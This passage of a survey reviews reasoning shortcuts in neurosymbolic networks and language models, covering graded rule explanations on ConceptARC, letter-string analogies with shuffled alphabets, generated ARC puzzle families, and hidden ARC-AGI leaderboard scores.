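The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. For XOR, knowing that one image shows a 1 rules out the flip. Marconato and colleagues report that concept labels have prevented all shortcuts in experiments on digit sums, patterns of coloured shapes, and rendered objects, but not on a driving task called BDD-OIA. A possible reason, based on Takemura and colleagues' analysis, is that every concept in BDD-OIA needs a label. Their program removed the task's shortcuts only by fixing all 21 concepts.

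Labels may also make no difference if the network already recognizes the concepts well. Xu labelled the digits in a quarter of the training pairs whose product was 0, and the networks produced 101 shortcuts, compared with 94 without the labels. Xu attributes this to the network learning to recognize each digit from pairs where its partner is not 0, which make up 90% of the pairs it appears in.

A version that needs fewer labels uses a few labelled examples of each concept as prototypes, and the network classifies new images by their similarity to these prototypes. Like full labelling, it worked on the same three kinds of task and failed on BDD-OIA. It depends on the network representing images of the same concept similarly. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) instead changed how the network's outputs connect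 to the rule, matching each output to one logical statement. This reduced shortcuts on variants of the digit tasks.

Training on several tasks that share concepts can help even without concept labels, if the tasks complement one another. Suppose the network from the earlier example, trained on the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2), must also predict whether the first digit is larger. The added task rules out the earlier misreading, but the network can still satisfy both tasks by reading 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6.

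Marconato and colleagues recommend combining the sum with the product. They write that only the correct reading then fits these two pairs, but swapping 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sums nor the products. Adding the comparison as a third task, or 4 and 3 as a third training pair, would exclude the swaps. The experiments they cite for combining tasks are all on digit arithmetic, so it is unclear how well the remedy would work for driving.

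## The rules language models state on ConceptARC

A correct ARC grid doesn't show whether the network followed the intended rule. With a large language model, researchers can at least ask for the rule. These models, trained on vast amounts of text, can attempt a new puzzle from a written prompt without first training on it. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) asked several models for an answer grid and a rule in words, and graded the rules by hand.

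### One concept, many puzzles

The puzzles come from ConceptARC, which Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell designed in 2023 to test whether a solver understands an idea in general or can only use it in one puzzle. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "extend to boundary". Each concept has ten handmade puzzles with three test inputs each, for a total of 480.

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* describes three puzzles about sameness. In the first, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape, and in the second, only the lines that run in the same direction. In the third, a grey line divides the grid in half, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical and only the left one if they aren't. A solver that only compares outlines might solve the first puzzle but not the other two.

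The designers kept the puzzles easy for people. With three attempts, people solved between 83% and 97% of the test inputs, depending on the concept, while GPT-4 scored below 30% on 15 of the 16 concepts. The designers admit that a few puzzles have more than one reasonable answer and that a few others can be solved by copying the test input. They relied on variety to make it very unlikely that a program could use shortcuts to solve most of the puzzles in a group.

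That protects well against any single trick, but a model may have many. Beger and colleagues found the same few techniques in rules for many different concepts: drawing a box around something, checking which cells touch, or tracing a path to the edge of the grid.

### Grading the rule as well as the grid

Beger and colleagues tested o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. All four are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A preview version of o3 had scored up to 88% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and the researchers wanted to know whether such models were using the ideas the puzzles were designed to test. Each model had one attempt at each test input and received the grids either as text, with a digit for each colour, or as images.

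The human answers came from the 2023 study, in which people saw the puzzles as pictures and drew their answers in an editor. Anyone who solved a test input then described the solution in words. The study excluded people who failed the simplest puzzles or gave empty or nonsensical descriptions.

Graders put each rule in one of three categories. An incorrect rule doesn't work on the demonstrations. A correct but unintended rule works on them but misses the idea the designers had in mind. A correct and intended rule works on them and captures that idea.

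One puzzle in the "extract objects" group shows a shape on a patterned background, and the output is the shape alone. Here is a made-up input of the same kind in the text format, where 1 is blue, 2 is red and 4 is yellow:

```
1 4 1 4 1 4
4 1 4 1 4 1
1 4 1 2 1 4
4 1 2 2 2 1
1 4 1 2 1 4
4 1 4 1 4 1
```

The correct output is a red plus sign on a black three-by-three grid. One person's written rule for the real puzzle was to take the shape imposed on the background pattern and use it as the solution. o3's rule was to find the one colour absent from both the first row and the first column, cut out the smallest rectangle that contains all of that colour, and turn everything else in the rectangle black.

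In the made-up grid, the first row and column contain only 1s and 4s, so o3's rule selects 2 and gives the right output. If the plus sign were two rows higher, its tip would be in the first row and no colour would meet o3's condition, but the person's rule would still work. Graders marked o3's rule as correct but unintended. Moving the shape would reveal that the rule is unintended, but changing the colours wouldn't, because the rule works with any set of colours.

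### Right grids with unintended rules

Given the puzzles as text and without access to the programming language Python, o3 solved 77.1% of the test inputs, compared with 73% for people on their first attempt. The table covers the settings in which models could use Python and a medium amount of reasoning. Beger and colleagues graded the rules of all three models in the table for the full set of test inputs only in these settings. They didn't grade o4-mini's rules.

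| Solver and input | Right grids | Of the right grids: intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Of the wrong grids: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 29.6% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 27.6% |
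| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 20.1% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | not collected |

When o3 was given the tasks as text, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's correct grids. The first version of the study gave 28% and 8%. Without Python, o3 scored 77.1%, and about 32% of its correct grids came with such a rule.

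The unintended rules were also less reliable. If we convert the percentages into numbers of puzzles, o3's grid was right in 96% of the cases where it stated the intended rule, but in only 55% of those where it stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. Harder puzzles may explain some of this difference by leading to both unintended rules and wrong grids. But we would also expect the difference if many of the unintended rules were shortcuts that fail on new inputs.

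o3 solved about 20 percentage points more of the test inputs than Claude, but each model stated the intended rule for about 57% of them. Roughly half of o3's lead came from correct grids for which it stated an unintended rule. The other half came from o3 applying the intended rule more reliably, though some of Claude's grids were marked wrong only because of their format.

### What the unintended rules look like

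Some of the rules, like the arithmetic rule for border thickness in puzzle 3a301edc, depend on the numbers that encode the colours. In one "above and below" puzzle, the solver has to identify a colour that is out of place. o3 chose the colour with the larger number, which happened to be right in both demonstrations. A learner with built-in colour symmetry couldn't use this rule either.

Other rules use a feature that usually coincides with the intended one. In one puzzle, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works because the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one, and it would have worked on all three of the puzzle's test inputs. But if a thin cross lay on top of a large solid square, Claude would wrongly choose the cross under this rule.

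In a third puzzle, the only two plausible answers were a cyan line along the top or a cyan line down the right side. The orientation of the shapes determines the answer, but o3 ignored it and looked for a cyan cell already in the grid. Beger and colleagues point out that such a rule would be right about half the time by chance.

Some unintended rules are close to the intended one. For an "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini proposed turning a magenta cell black if it touched a black region that reached the edge of the grid, which is close to a definition of "outside". The rule would not change the middle cell of a solid three-by-three magenta block, because that cell touches no black, but it could work every time on smaller shapes.

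So an unintended rule isn't always a shortcut, if a shortcut is a rule that can fail where the intended one works. The revised study, which has a new title, uses more careful wording. Its main text attributes the unintended rules to "less-abstract, often domain-specific patterns", where earlier versions called them surface-level "shortcuts", though its appendix still uses the older word.

The concept about overlapping shapes had the highest share of unintended rules. Of the models' text-based rules that worked on its demonstrations, 71% were unintended. Next was "clean up", in which the solver has to remove stray cells from a picture, at 52%. In one of these puzzles, o3 recoloured each cell to match most of its four neighbours, without identifying the objects that the stray cells were obscuring.

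### More reasoning and the use of Python

Users can set how much reasoning OpenAI's models do. With text input, raising the effort from low to medium increased o3's accuracy by about eight points, with or without Python. The next table gives the share of all 480 replies in each category, calculated from the study's figures. The remaining replies had no clear rule.

| o3 with text input | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
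|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 68.3% | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Medium effort | 77.1% | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| Low effort, with Python | 67.9% | 48% | 28% | 21% |
| Medium effort, with Python | 75.6% | 57% | 29% | 14% |

Without Python, the extra reasoning hardly changed how often o3 stated the intended rule. o3 stated fewer rules that failed on the demonstrations and more unintended rules that fitted them. Beger and colleagues suggest that models produce some of their most elaborate rules by searching for anything that fits after simpler patterns have failed. If so, more time to search would produce more of these rules. With Python, the extra reasoning raised the share of intended rules by nine percentage points. o3 answered the full set only once in each setting, so small differences may be due to chance.

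For 412 of the 480 test inputs, o3 stated the intended rule in at least one of the four text settings, but the kind of rule it states can change from run to run. When Beger and colleagues ran o3, Claude and Gemini three times on 48 test inputs, the overall proportion of rules receiving each grade stayed about the same, but each model's rules received the same grade in all three runs for only a little over half of the inputs.

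### Pictures instead of digits

All four models did far worse with images. Without Python, none solved more than about 8% of the test inputs, and more reasoning didn't help o3. With both Python and medium reasoning effort, o3 reached 29.2%, the best result with images. The models used Python to run image-processing programs, which partly made up for their difficulty in recognising grid sizes.

Accuracy understates how many of the intended rules the models found. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test inputs, and it did so alongside about 28% of its wrong grids. Without Python, the gap between stated rules and correct grids was larger. o3 stated the intended rule for about 30% of the test inputs but drew the correct grid for 5.6%.

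These are mostly failures of rule execution, as defined in the first section, though the model often seems to have misread the picture before applying the rule. Graders found signs of misreading, such as a wrong grid size or a slightly misplaced object, in 49% of o3's replies with Python, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. When o3 had the intended rule, it drew the right grid about half the time from images, compared with 96% from text. It also found the intended rule less often from images than from text, where it stated that rule for 57% of the test inputs.

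### Whether the stated rule is the one the model used

These findings assume that the models used their stated rules to produce their grids. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule accurately described the accompanying grid. With text, it did in 98% of o3's replies, 94% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's, excluding replies with an unusable grid or an unclear rule. The figures for images were similar, and graders judged that 97% of o3's rules matched their grids. Many of o3's wrong grids came with the intended rule, so the graders must have made allowances for misread pictures.

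This is good evidence that the models don't usually state one rule and draw a grid that follows another, but it can't show how a model found its answer. On the extraction puzzle, "take the shape" and "find the colour missing from the first row and column" give the same grid, so either description would match. A model could recognise the shape, draw it, and then describe it by the missing colour because that is easy to state precisely in digits. A model could also find the answer from a pattern in the digits and then give a more natural explanation.

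The difference in accuracy between intended and unintended rules suggests that the stated rules reflect something about how the models solve the puzzles. A more direct test would be to change the puzzle so that the two rules produce different grids, for instance by moving the shape into the first row, and see which grid the model produces. Researchers with access to a model's internals could also use probes, as Deliège and colleagues did with Vision ARC, but probes have a related problem, since they may find information the model doesn't use.

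### How fair the comparison with people is

Graders couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids, because the rule was missing, unclear or didn't answer the question. Leaving these out raises people's share of unintended or incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. If all the unclassified rules had been unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, slightly below o3's 27% but above Claude's 19%.

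A bigger gap is the lack of human rules for wrong grids. People stated the intended rule in at least 54% of all their attempts, compared with o3's 57%, but the true human figure is probably higher, because the 2023 study found that many human errors were careless slips or near misses by people who had clearly understood the idea. On the puzzles that both people and models solved, people were more likely to state the intended rule, but the data don't allow a comparison on the rest.

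The grades also depend on judgement. At least two members of the team agreed on each grade, using the designers' own statements of the rules. To check consistency, four members independently graded the same 192 rules. Any two of them agreed on 85% of the rules on average, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the study's authors also helped design ConceptARC, so they are good judges of what the designers meant, though a sensible rule may still differ from the one the designers had in mind.

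Grading by hand is slow, and Beger and colleagues had little success using language models as graders. *HERO'S JOURNEY* had better results in its text games, where a language model's grades matched those of two human graders about as closely as the humans' grades matched each other. But its graders only had to decide how much of a known rule the explanation had captured, which is easier than judging whether an unexpected rule works.

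Another difficulty is that people saw pictures and the models in the main comparison saw digits. Beger and colleagues counted words and found that people more often mentioned objects, shapes and lines, while models more often mentioned cells, rows and values. Some of this difference is to be expected from the format, because a shape stands out in a picture, but a model reading rows of digits has to put it together from separate cells. People might also write about rows and columns if they had to work from digits, but nobody has tested this.

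The results with images suggest that the digits aren't the whole explanation. About 30% of o3's correct grids from images came with an unintended or incorrect rule, a slightly higher share than from text. But o3 used Python to read the images and may have turned them back into numbers. Without Python, it solved only 27 of the test inputs, too few for a useful comparison.

Beger and colleagues reply that the format doesn't affect their main argument. People had taken high scores on these same digit grids as evidence that models reason with human-like ideas, and the rules the models stated show that high scores aren't enough to establish this.

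### Newer models

The graded models all date from 2025, and no study seems to have graded the rules that later models state on ConceptARC. The October 2026 revision includes one newer model, GPT-5.2, but scores only the grids it produces, and on other puzzles. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 have since risen a great deal, to 97.5% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so the proportions for o3 may no longer be typical.

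In the closest follow-up, *PotARCin*, three of the same researchers (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, write the rule for each ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle as a Python program. They ran each program on hundreds of new inputs. This avoids having to judge the wording, because a rule in unusual terms passes if it gives the right grids. The models also had to recognise valid examples of the rule, make up a new one, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input.

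The five models produced the correct grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five other tests on only 21% to 58%. Some drop is inevitable when a model has to pass five tests instead of one. No model passed all five tests on more than 8% of the 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote.

*PotARCin* also reports that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. When a model's program solved the puzzle's published examples but its answer to another test was wrong, the answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. This is less surprising than it seems, because a wrong answer must contradict a fully correct program. The more useful finding is that a model can write a working program and still fail to recognise or produce examples of the same rule. However, each test began in a new conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again and may have inferred a different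 one.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used more test inputs in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on ConceptARC's 16 concepts, gave each puzzle three demonstrations and ten test inputs, and tested eight models with public weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test inputs. It solved at least one of the ten in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. As with Vision ARC on the original ConceptARC, the gap could come from rules that work for only some inputs or from mistakes in applying good ones. The study didn't grade any rules, so its results don't show how often each happened.

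The models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. The new puzzles may be harder, but the models may also have seen some of the original ones in training, as those have been public since 2023. Some may also have been in o3's training data.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained VARC, the Vision ARC network, from scratch on the new puzzles. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it solved 18% of the test inputs, and it solved all ten test inputs for 2% of the puzzles. With 24, it solved 77% of the test inputs, and all ten for 58% of the puzzles, more than any language model solved with three. More demonstrations rule out more unintended rules, but they also give the network more practice in applying the right one, and this experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

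## Language models given ambiguous examples or unfamiliar symbols

Grading a model's stated rules relies on the model's own account of its answers. Researchers can avoid this by changing a puzzle's symbols, size or orientation while keeping the rule the same. They can also give a model examples that fit two rules equally well and see which rule it follows on a new case.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

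In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change, such as abcd to abce, and must change another, such as ijkl, in the same way. Most people answer ijkm, though the rule "replace the last letter with e" also fits the example and gives ijke. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these problems as a simple way to study how people reason by analogy. In 2023, three psychologists reported that GPT-3 outperformed university students on most types of these problems. But the ordinary alphabet is very common in a language model's training text, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences.

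Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave similar problems to 263 people and three GPT models. Some problems used an alphabet with up to 20 letters out of place, and others used an alphabet of non-letter symbols in a fixed order. A symmetric learner, as defined in the first section, would do equally well with any alphabet it is shown.

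On the simplest problems, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3, 45.2% for GPT-4 and 35.0% for GPT-3.5. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols. The gap between people and models was smaller on harder problems, which added complications such as reversed strings or distracting letters. With three complications, people averaged 26.0% and the best model 19.5%, and the choice of alphabet made little difference to either.

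Lewis and Mitchell also tested digit matrices, text versions of Raven's matrices in which the solver fills in a missing entry.

| Solver | Original matrices | Symbols instead of digits | Missing entry in a random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 79.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

Replacing digits with unfamiliar symbols did not meaningfully hurt performance here. The symbol version left out problems in which the digits increase or decrease, because the symbols have no order. The solver only had to see which entries were the same. Letter-string problems with a shuffled alphabet require the solver to look up the order in a list, so the models' trouble with them may come from the lookup rather than the unfamiliar symbols. But moving the missing entry lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points, even though that change requires no lookup.

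### Counting positions and choosing a rule

Webb, Holyoak and Lu, who reported the GPT-3 result, made a similar argument in their 2024 reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They attribute the failures to counting, which language models of the time did badly. They used a shuffled alphabet that begins xylkwbfzt and has jrqahvgm as its 11th to 18th letters.

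In one problem, qahv changes to qahm, and the solver has to change kwbf in the same way. The first three letters stay the same, and the last letter moves two places in this alphabet, from v (16th) to m (18th). The last letter of kwbf is f (7th), and t comes two places later, so the answer is kwbt.

GPT-4 did worse than people on problems with a shuffled alphabet, but about as well as people when it could write and run code. It used the code mainly to look up the letters' positions. With code, it solved 40 of 60 problems based on neighbouring letters and 30 of 60 based on steps of two. It did about equally well with a second shuffled alphabet that Webb and colleagues made up, so it hadn't simply memorised published problems.

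Some of the improvement could come from extra reasoning rather than better counting, however, because Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually worked through the problem step by step. Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that their models could generally name the letter before or after a given one in an altered alphabet, which is all that some of the simplest problems require. Difficulty with counting therefore explains failures on steps of two better than failures on these simplest problems.

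Other errors come from ambiguity. In another problem, xklyw changes to xylkw. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the problem's alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For hrqaj, sorting gives jrqah and swapping gives haqrj. Of the 50 errors that GPT-4 made with code, 23 followed a valid alternative rule of this sort. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, 39% of people's errors did so.

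GPT-4's errors were most consistent on problems that require replacing an out-of-place letter. With steps of two, it got all ten wrong, but each answer followed a valid rule other than the one the experimenters intended, so better counting wouldn't have helped.

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the problems to five newer models. Each answered 600 problems based on neighbouring letters and 600 based on steps of two.

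| Model | Neighbouring letters | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

In the earlier study, people scored 51.5% on problems with steps of two. Four of the five models now do better, and GPT-5.4 is nearly perfect. Long and colleagues don't mention letting the models run code. If the models couldn't run code, GPT-5.4 can find the positions by reasoning alone. But all the problems use the same shuffled alphabet and have been public for years.

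Replacing an out-of-place letter is still difficult for some models. On these problems with steps of two, Kimi-K3 got 48% right, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. Long and colleagues counted only the intended answer as correct and didn't check whether the wrong answers followed another valid rule, as GPT-4's had. Qwen3.8-27B's low score could therefore reflect a consistent preference for a different rule. GPT-5.4 scored at least 93% on every type of problem, so it nearly always chose the intended rule.

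### Shape or colour

Letter-string problems have an official answer even when the example is ambiguous. In *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) instead used examples with no correct generalisation, so that the answers would show only a model's biases. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, which accept both text and images, using photographs of toy blocks or written descriptions of them.

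In one task, the model is told that a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", and then has to name a yellow cube. If it answers "dax", it is generalising by shape, and if it answers "fep", by colour. In a second task, the model sees three objects of the same shape and colour, all with the same invented name, and decides whether the name also applies to objects that match them only in shape or only in colour. In a third, it picks the odd one out from a group in which, for example, one object has a different shape and another has a different colour.

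Overall, the models preferred shape to colour. People have the same preference from early childhood, so a model that shares it will often agree with them about what an ambiguous example means. In the two naming tasks, all three models favoured shape more strongly with photographs than with text. In the odd-one-out task, Gemini did too, but the other two models favoured shape more strongly with text. For GPT-4o mini, that difference could be due to chance.

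The order in which a description listed an object's properties also affected which rule the models inferred. They were more likely to generalise by shape after reading about "an object that has shape cube and color red" than after reading the same facts in the opposite order. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the order as a hint, since people sometimes mention the most useful property first. If so, the models are making a reasonable guess about what the writer meant.

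When given descriptions of three identical green cubes, each called a "dax", Claude and GPT-4o mini did not apply the name to objects that matched only in color or only in shape. Requiring a "dax" to be both green and a cube fits the examples as well as requiring either feature alone.

These models are from 2024, and sorting toy blocks is much simpler than solving an ARC puzzle. But choosing how to sort the blocks resembles choosing between "keep the largest" and "keep the red one", and the results suggest a model's choice could depend on whether it receives a puzzle as text or an image.

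### Fresh puzzles from familiar families

In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) used ARC-TGI, a collection of programs that generate new ARC puzzles. Each program produces a family of puzzles with the same rule but different colours, positions, objects and grid sizes. The researchers trained three small pre-trained models on up to 200 families and tested them on new puzzles.

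| Model | New puzzles from the training families | Original ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.4% | 3.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 32.8% | 2.75% |
| T5Gemma | 21.1% | 2.0% |

Success within a family hardly carried over to the original puzzles. The scores in the last column are even inflated, because each is the best from several points in training. But most of the original evaluation puzzles are harder and have rules the models hadn't practised, so the drop is better evidence about the models' ability to infer new rules than about whether they learned the practised ones properly.

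Changing the grid size tests that better, because the families stay the same. Nishat and colleagues trained each model either on grids of up to 15 by 15 cells or on grids larger than 16 by 16, then tested it on both.

| Model | Small grids, after training on small | Large grids, after training on small | Large grids, after training on large | Small grids, after training on large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
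| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 24.3% | 65.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1% | 12.7% | 42.4% | 36.4% |
| T5Gemma | 64.4% | 5.9% | 33.9% | 45.0% |

Qwen3-1.7B did almost as well on large grids as on small ones when the training and test grids were the same size, so large grids aren't much harder in themselves. After training on small grids, it solved only about a quarter of the large ones. It may have learned rules that depend on grid size, or it may have learned the right rules but been unable to apply them in a much longer text, as with the Sudoku networks on unfamiliar sizes. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

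Qwen3-1.7B's success was also uneven. It did well on about 50 of 191 puzzle families but stayed near zero on many others. Training on more families raised the share of new puzzles it solved from a fixed set of 50 families, from 39.3% with 60 training families to 51.6% with 193. It must have learned something from the added families that helped with the others, perhaps basic skills such as copying and moving objects.

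Adding demonstrations had mixed effects. Going from one to four raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 36.7% to 51.9% but lowered T5Gemma's from 43.6% to 23.4%, possibly because T5Gemma handles long inputs poorly. The scores with one demonstration are surprisingly high, given that a single demonstration is usually consistent with many rules. The models probably recognised families from training and used what they had learned about them.

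Nishat and colleagues also trained the models to write a Python program for the rule instead of drawing the grid. This raised Qwen1.5-MoE's score from 33.7% to 59.0% and Qwen3-1.7B's from 44.3% to 52.3%. Writing a program avoids the mistakes that come with filling in a grid cell by cell. But the correct programs used in training also spell out each rule, so the gain doesn't come only from easier execution.

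### How far a family extends

Whoever writes a puzzle generator must decide which new inputs the rule covers, and the demonstrations may not settle this. In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues compare two generators for ARC puzzle a85d4709. Every demonstration is a three-by-three grid with one grey cell in each row, and the position of the grey cell determines the row's colour. One generator makes only three-by-three grids. The other makes wider grids, divides each row into three regions, and colours the row according to which region contains the odd cell. Both generators agree with the demonstrations, but the demonstrations give a solver little reason to think of regions.

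This choice greatly affects the scores. When Beger and colleagues tested the models' programs on puzzles from the broader set of generators, only about 3% passed. So a low score on regenerated puzzles may mean that the generator's author extended the rule in a way nobody could have inferred.

The programs were much more reliable with the narrower generators. Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five of their tests, leaving out those with trivial rules. They then tested its programs on thousands of further inputs, and every program that had passed before still passed. But when they repeated the other tests for ten rounds with new material, such as a different faulty example to repair, GPT-5.4 failed at least once on 15 of the 20 puzzles. Some of these failures may be due to chance variation in its replies.

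Some evidence also suggests that a model's internal state reflects a puzzle's rule separately from its appearance. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf and colleagues compared the vectors inside Qwen3.5-27B after it had read the demonstrations of different puzzles. In a middle layer, a puzzle's vector was closer to that of a second puzzle with the same type of action, such as recolouring or moving objects, than to that of a third with a different type in 73.4% of cases, where chance is 50%. When they compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure was still 71.6%, while a list of visual features gave about 60%. As with the probes on Vision ARC, this doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers.

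### Turning the grid

A language model usually reads a grid row by row, as one long string. A horizontal line of three green cells then appears as three 3s in a row, but in a vertical line the 3s are far apart:

```
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 3 0 0
0 3 3 3 0        0 0 3 0 0
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 3 0 0
```

In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether a puzzle's orientation affects GPT-4's performance. They gave it three types of simple grid puzzle in a horizontal and a vertical version, with 50 puzzles of each. They also tested replacing the grids with lists of objects and their properties, produced by a separate program.

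| Puzzles solved out of 50 | Grid, horizontal | Grid, vertical | Object list, horizontal | Object list, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

GPT-4's performance clearly depended on the orientation of the grid. It succeeded on the horizontal "fill" puzzles, but what it had learned worked only in that direction, so its success didn't show that it could fill shapes in general. Giving it lists of the objects in each grid removed nearly all of the difference between horizontal and vertical puzzles, so the main problem seems to have been recognising a vertical line as one object. The lists also helped in another way, because the program that made them chose the division of the grid into objects that it rated best for solving the puzzle.

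These results are from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models, but they explain why people began giving language models several versions of each puzzle. For example, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee added a rotated copy and a transposed copy, in which rows become columns, to make up for the model's one-dimensional input.

### Combining the versions

Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, used rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of ARC puzzles to choose among possible answers. Their language model gave the same answer different probabilities across these versions, even though they had trained it on transformed puzzles. One reason is that the model writes the grid one cell at a time and can't go back. Rotating the puzzle changes which cells it writes first, and so where an early mistake is likely.

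Let p be a puzzle, s a possible answer and g a transformation. For each g, the model assigns a probability to the transformed answer given the transformed puzzle, P_g(s) = P(gs | gp). A symmetric model would assign the same probability for every g. Franzen and colleagues multiply the probabilities for all the transformations and choose the answer with the highest product.

This differs from the voting used with TRM because an answer that is very unlikely in even one version of a puzzle is at a severe disadvantage. Suppose answer A has probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01 in three versions, and answer B has 0.3 in each. A is more likely in two of the three versions and would win a vote, but Franzen and colleagues' method chooses B because the product of its probabilities is 0.027, while A's is 0.0036.

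They also use a known theorem about such combinations. Take the geometric mean of the m probabilities for each answer, and let Z be the sum of these means over all answers. Dividing by Z gives a combined distribution, Q. If R is the true distribution of answers, then

KL(R ‖ Q) = (1/m) Σ_g KL(R ‖ P_g) + log Z

Z is at most 1, and equals 1 only if the model gives the same probabilities in every version. Log Z is therefore zero or negative, so Q is at least as close to the truth as the versions are on average. For a given average error, the more the versions disagree, the closer Q is to the truth.

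The whole system, which also used test-time training, solved 71.6% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles for about two cents each. But neither multiplying probabilities nor voting can correct a shortcut that the model applies consistently.

No study seems to have measured how often a current language model still solves ARC tasks when only the colours are changed. The test would take little work and would expose rules that depend on the numbers standing for the colours, such as o3's choice of the colour with the larger number. It could also show how much a model relies on having seen ARC before, as some may, since Gemini 3 used ARC's standard colour code unprompted.

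## Scores on hidden ARC-AGI tests and what they show

Anyone can download the public ARC puzzles and their answers, so a language model may have seen them in training. ARC Prize therefore bases its official scores on unpublished puzzles. It uses a semi-private set to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It uses a more closely guarded, fully private set for a yearly contest in which programs run offline. ARC Prize has also set up a panel of academics to audit its testing, and five AI companies sponsor its work on ARC-AGI-3.

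### From o3 to GPT-6.2

The best program in the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved up to 88% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, for about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 reached a similar score for about $12 per puzzle, largely because it made fewer attempts in parallel.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, takes people about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. As of early December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score of any commercial model ARC Prize had tested, 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. A system that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its answers reached 54% at about $30 per puzzle. In 2026, scores rose quickly on both ARC-AGI-2 and the new, interactive ARC-AGI-3.

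| Model, with 2026 release | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, model keeps only its notes | ARC-AGI-3, model also keeps its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 93.0% | 68.8% | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.72% |
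| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

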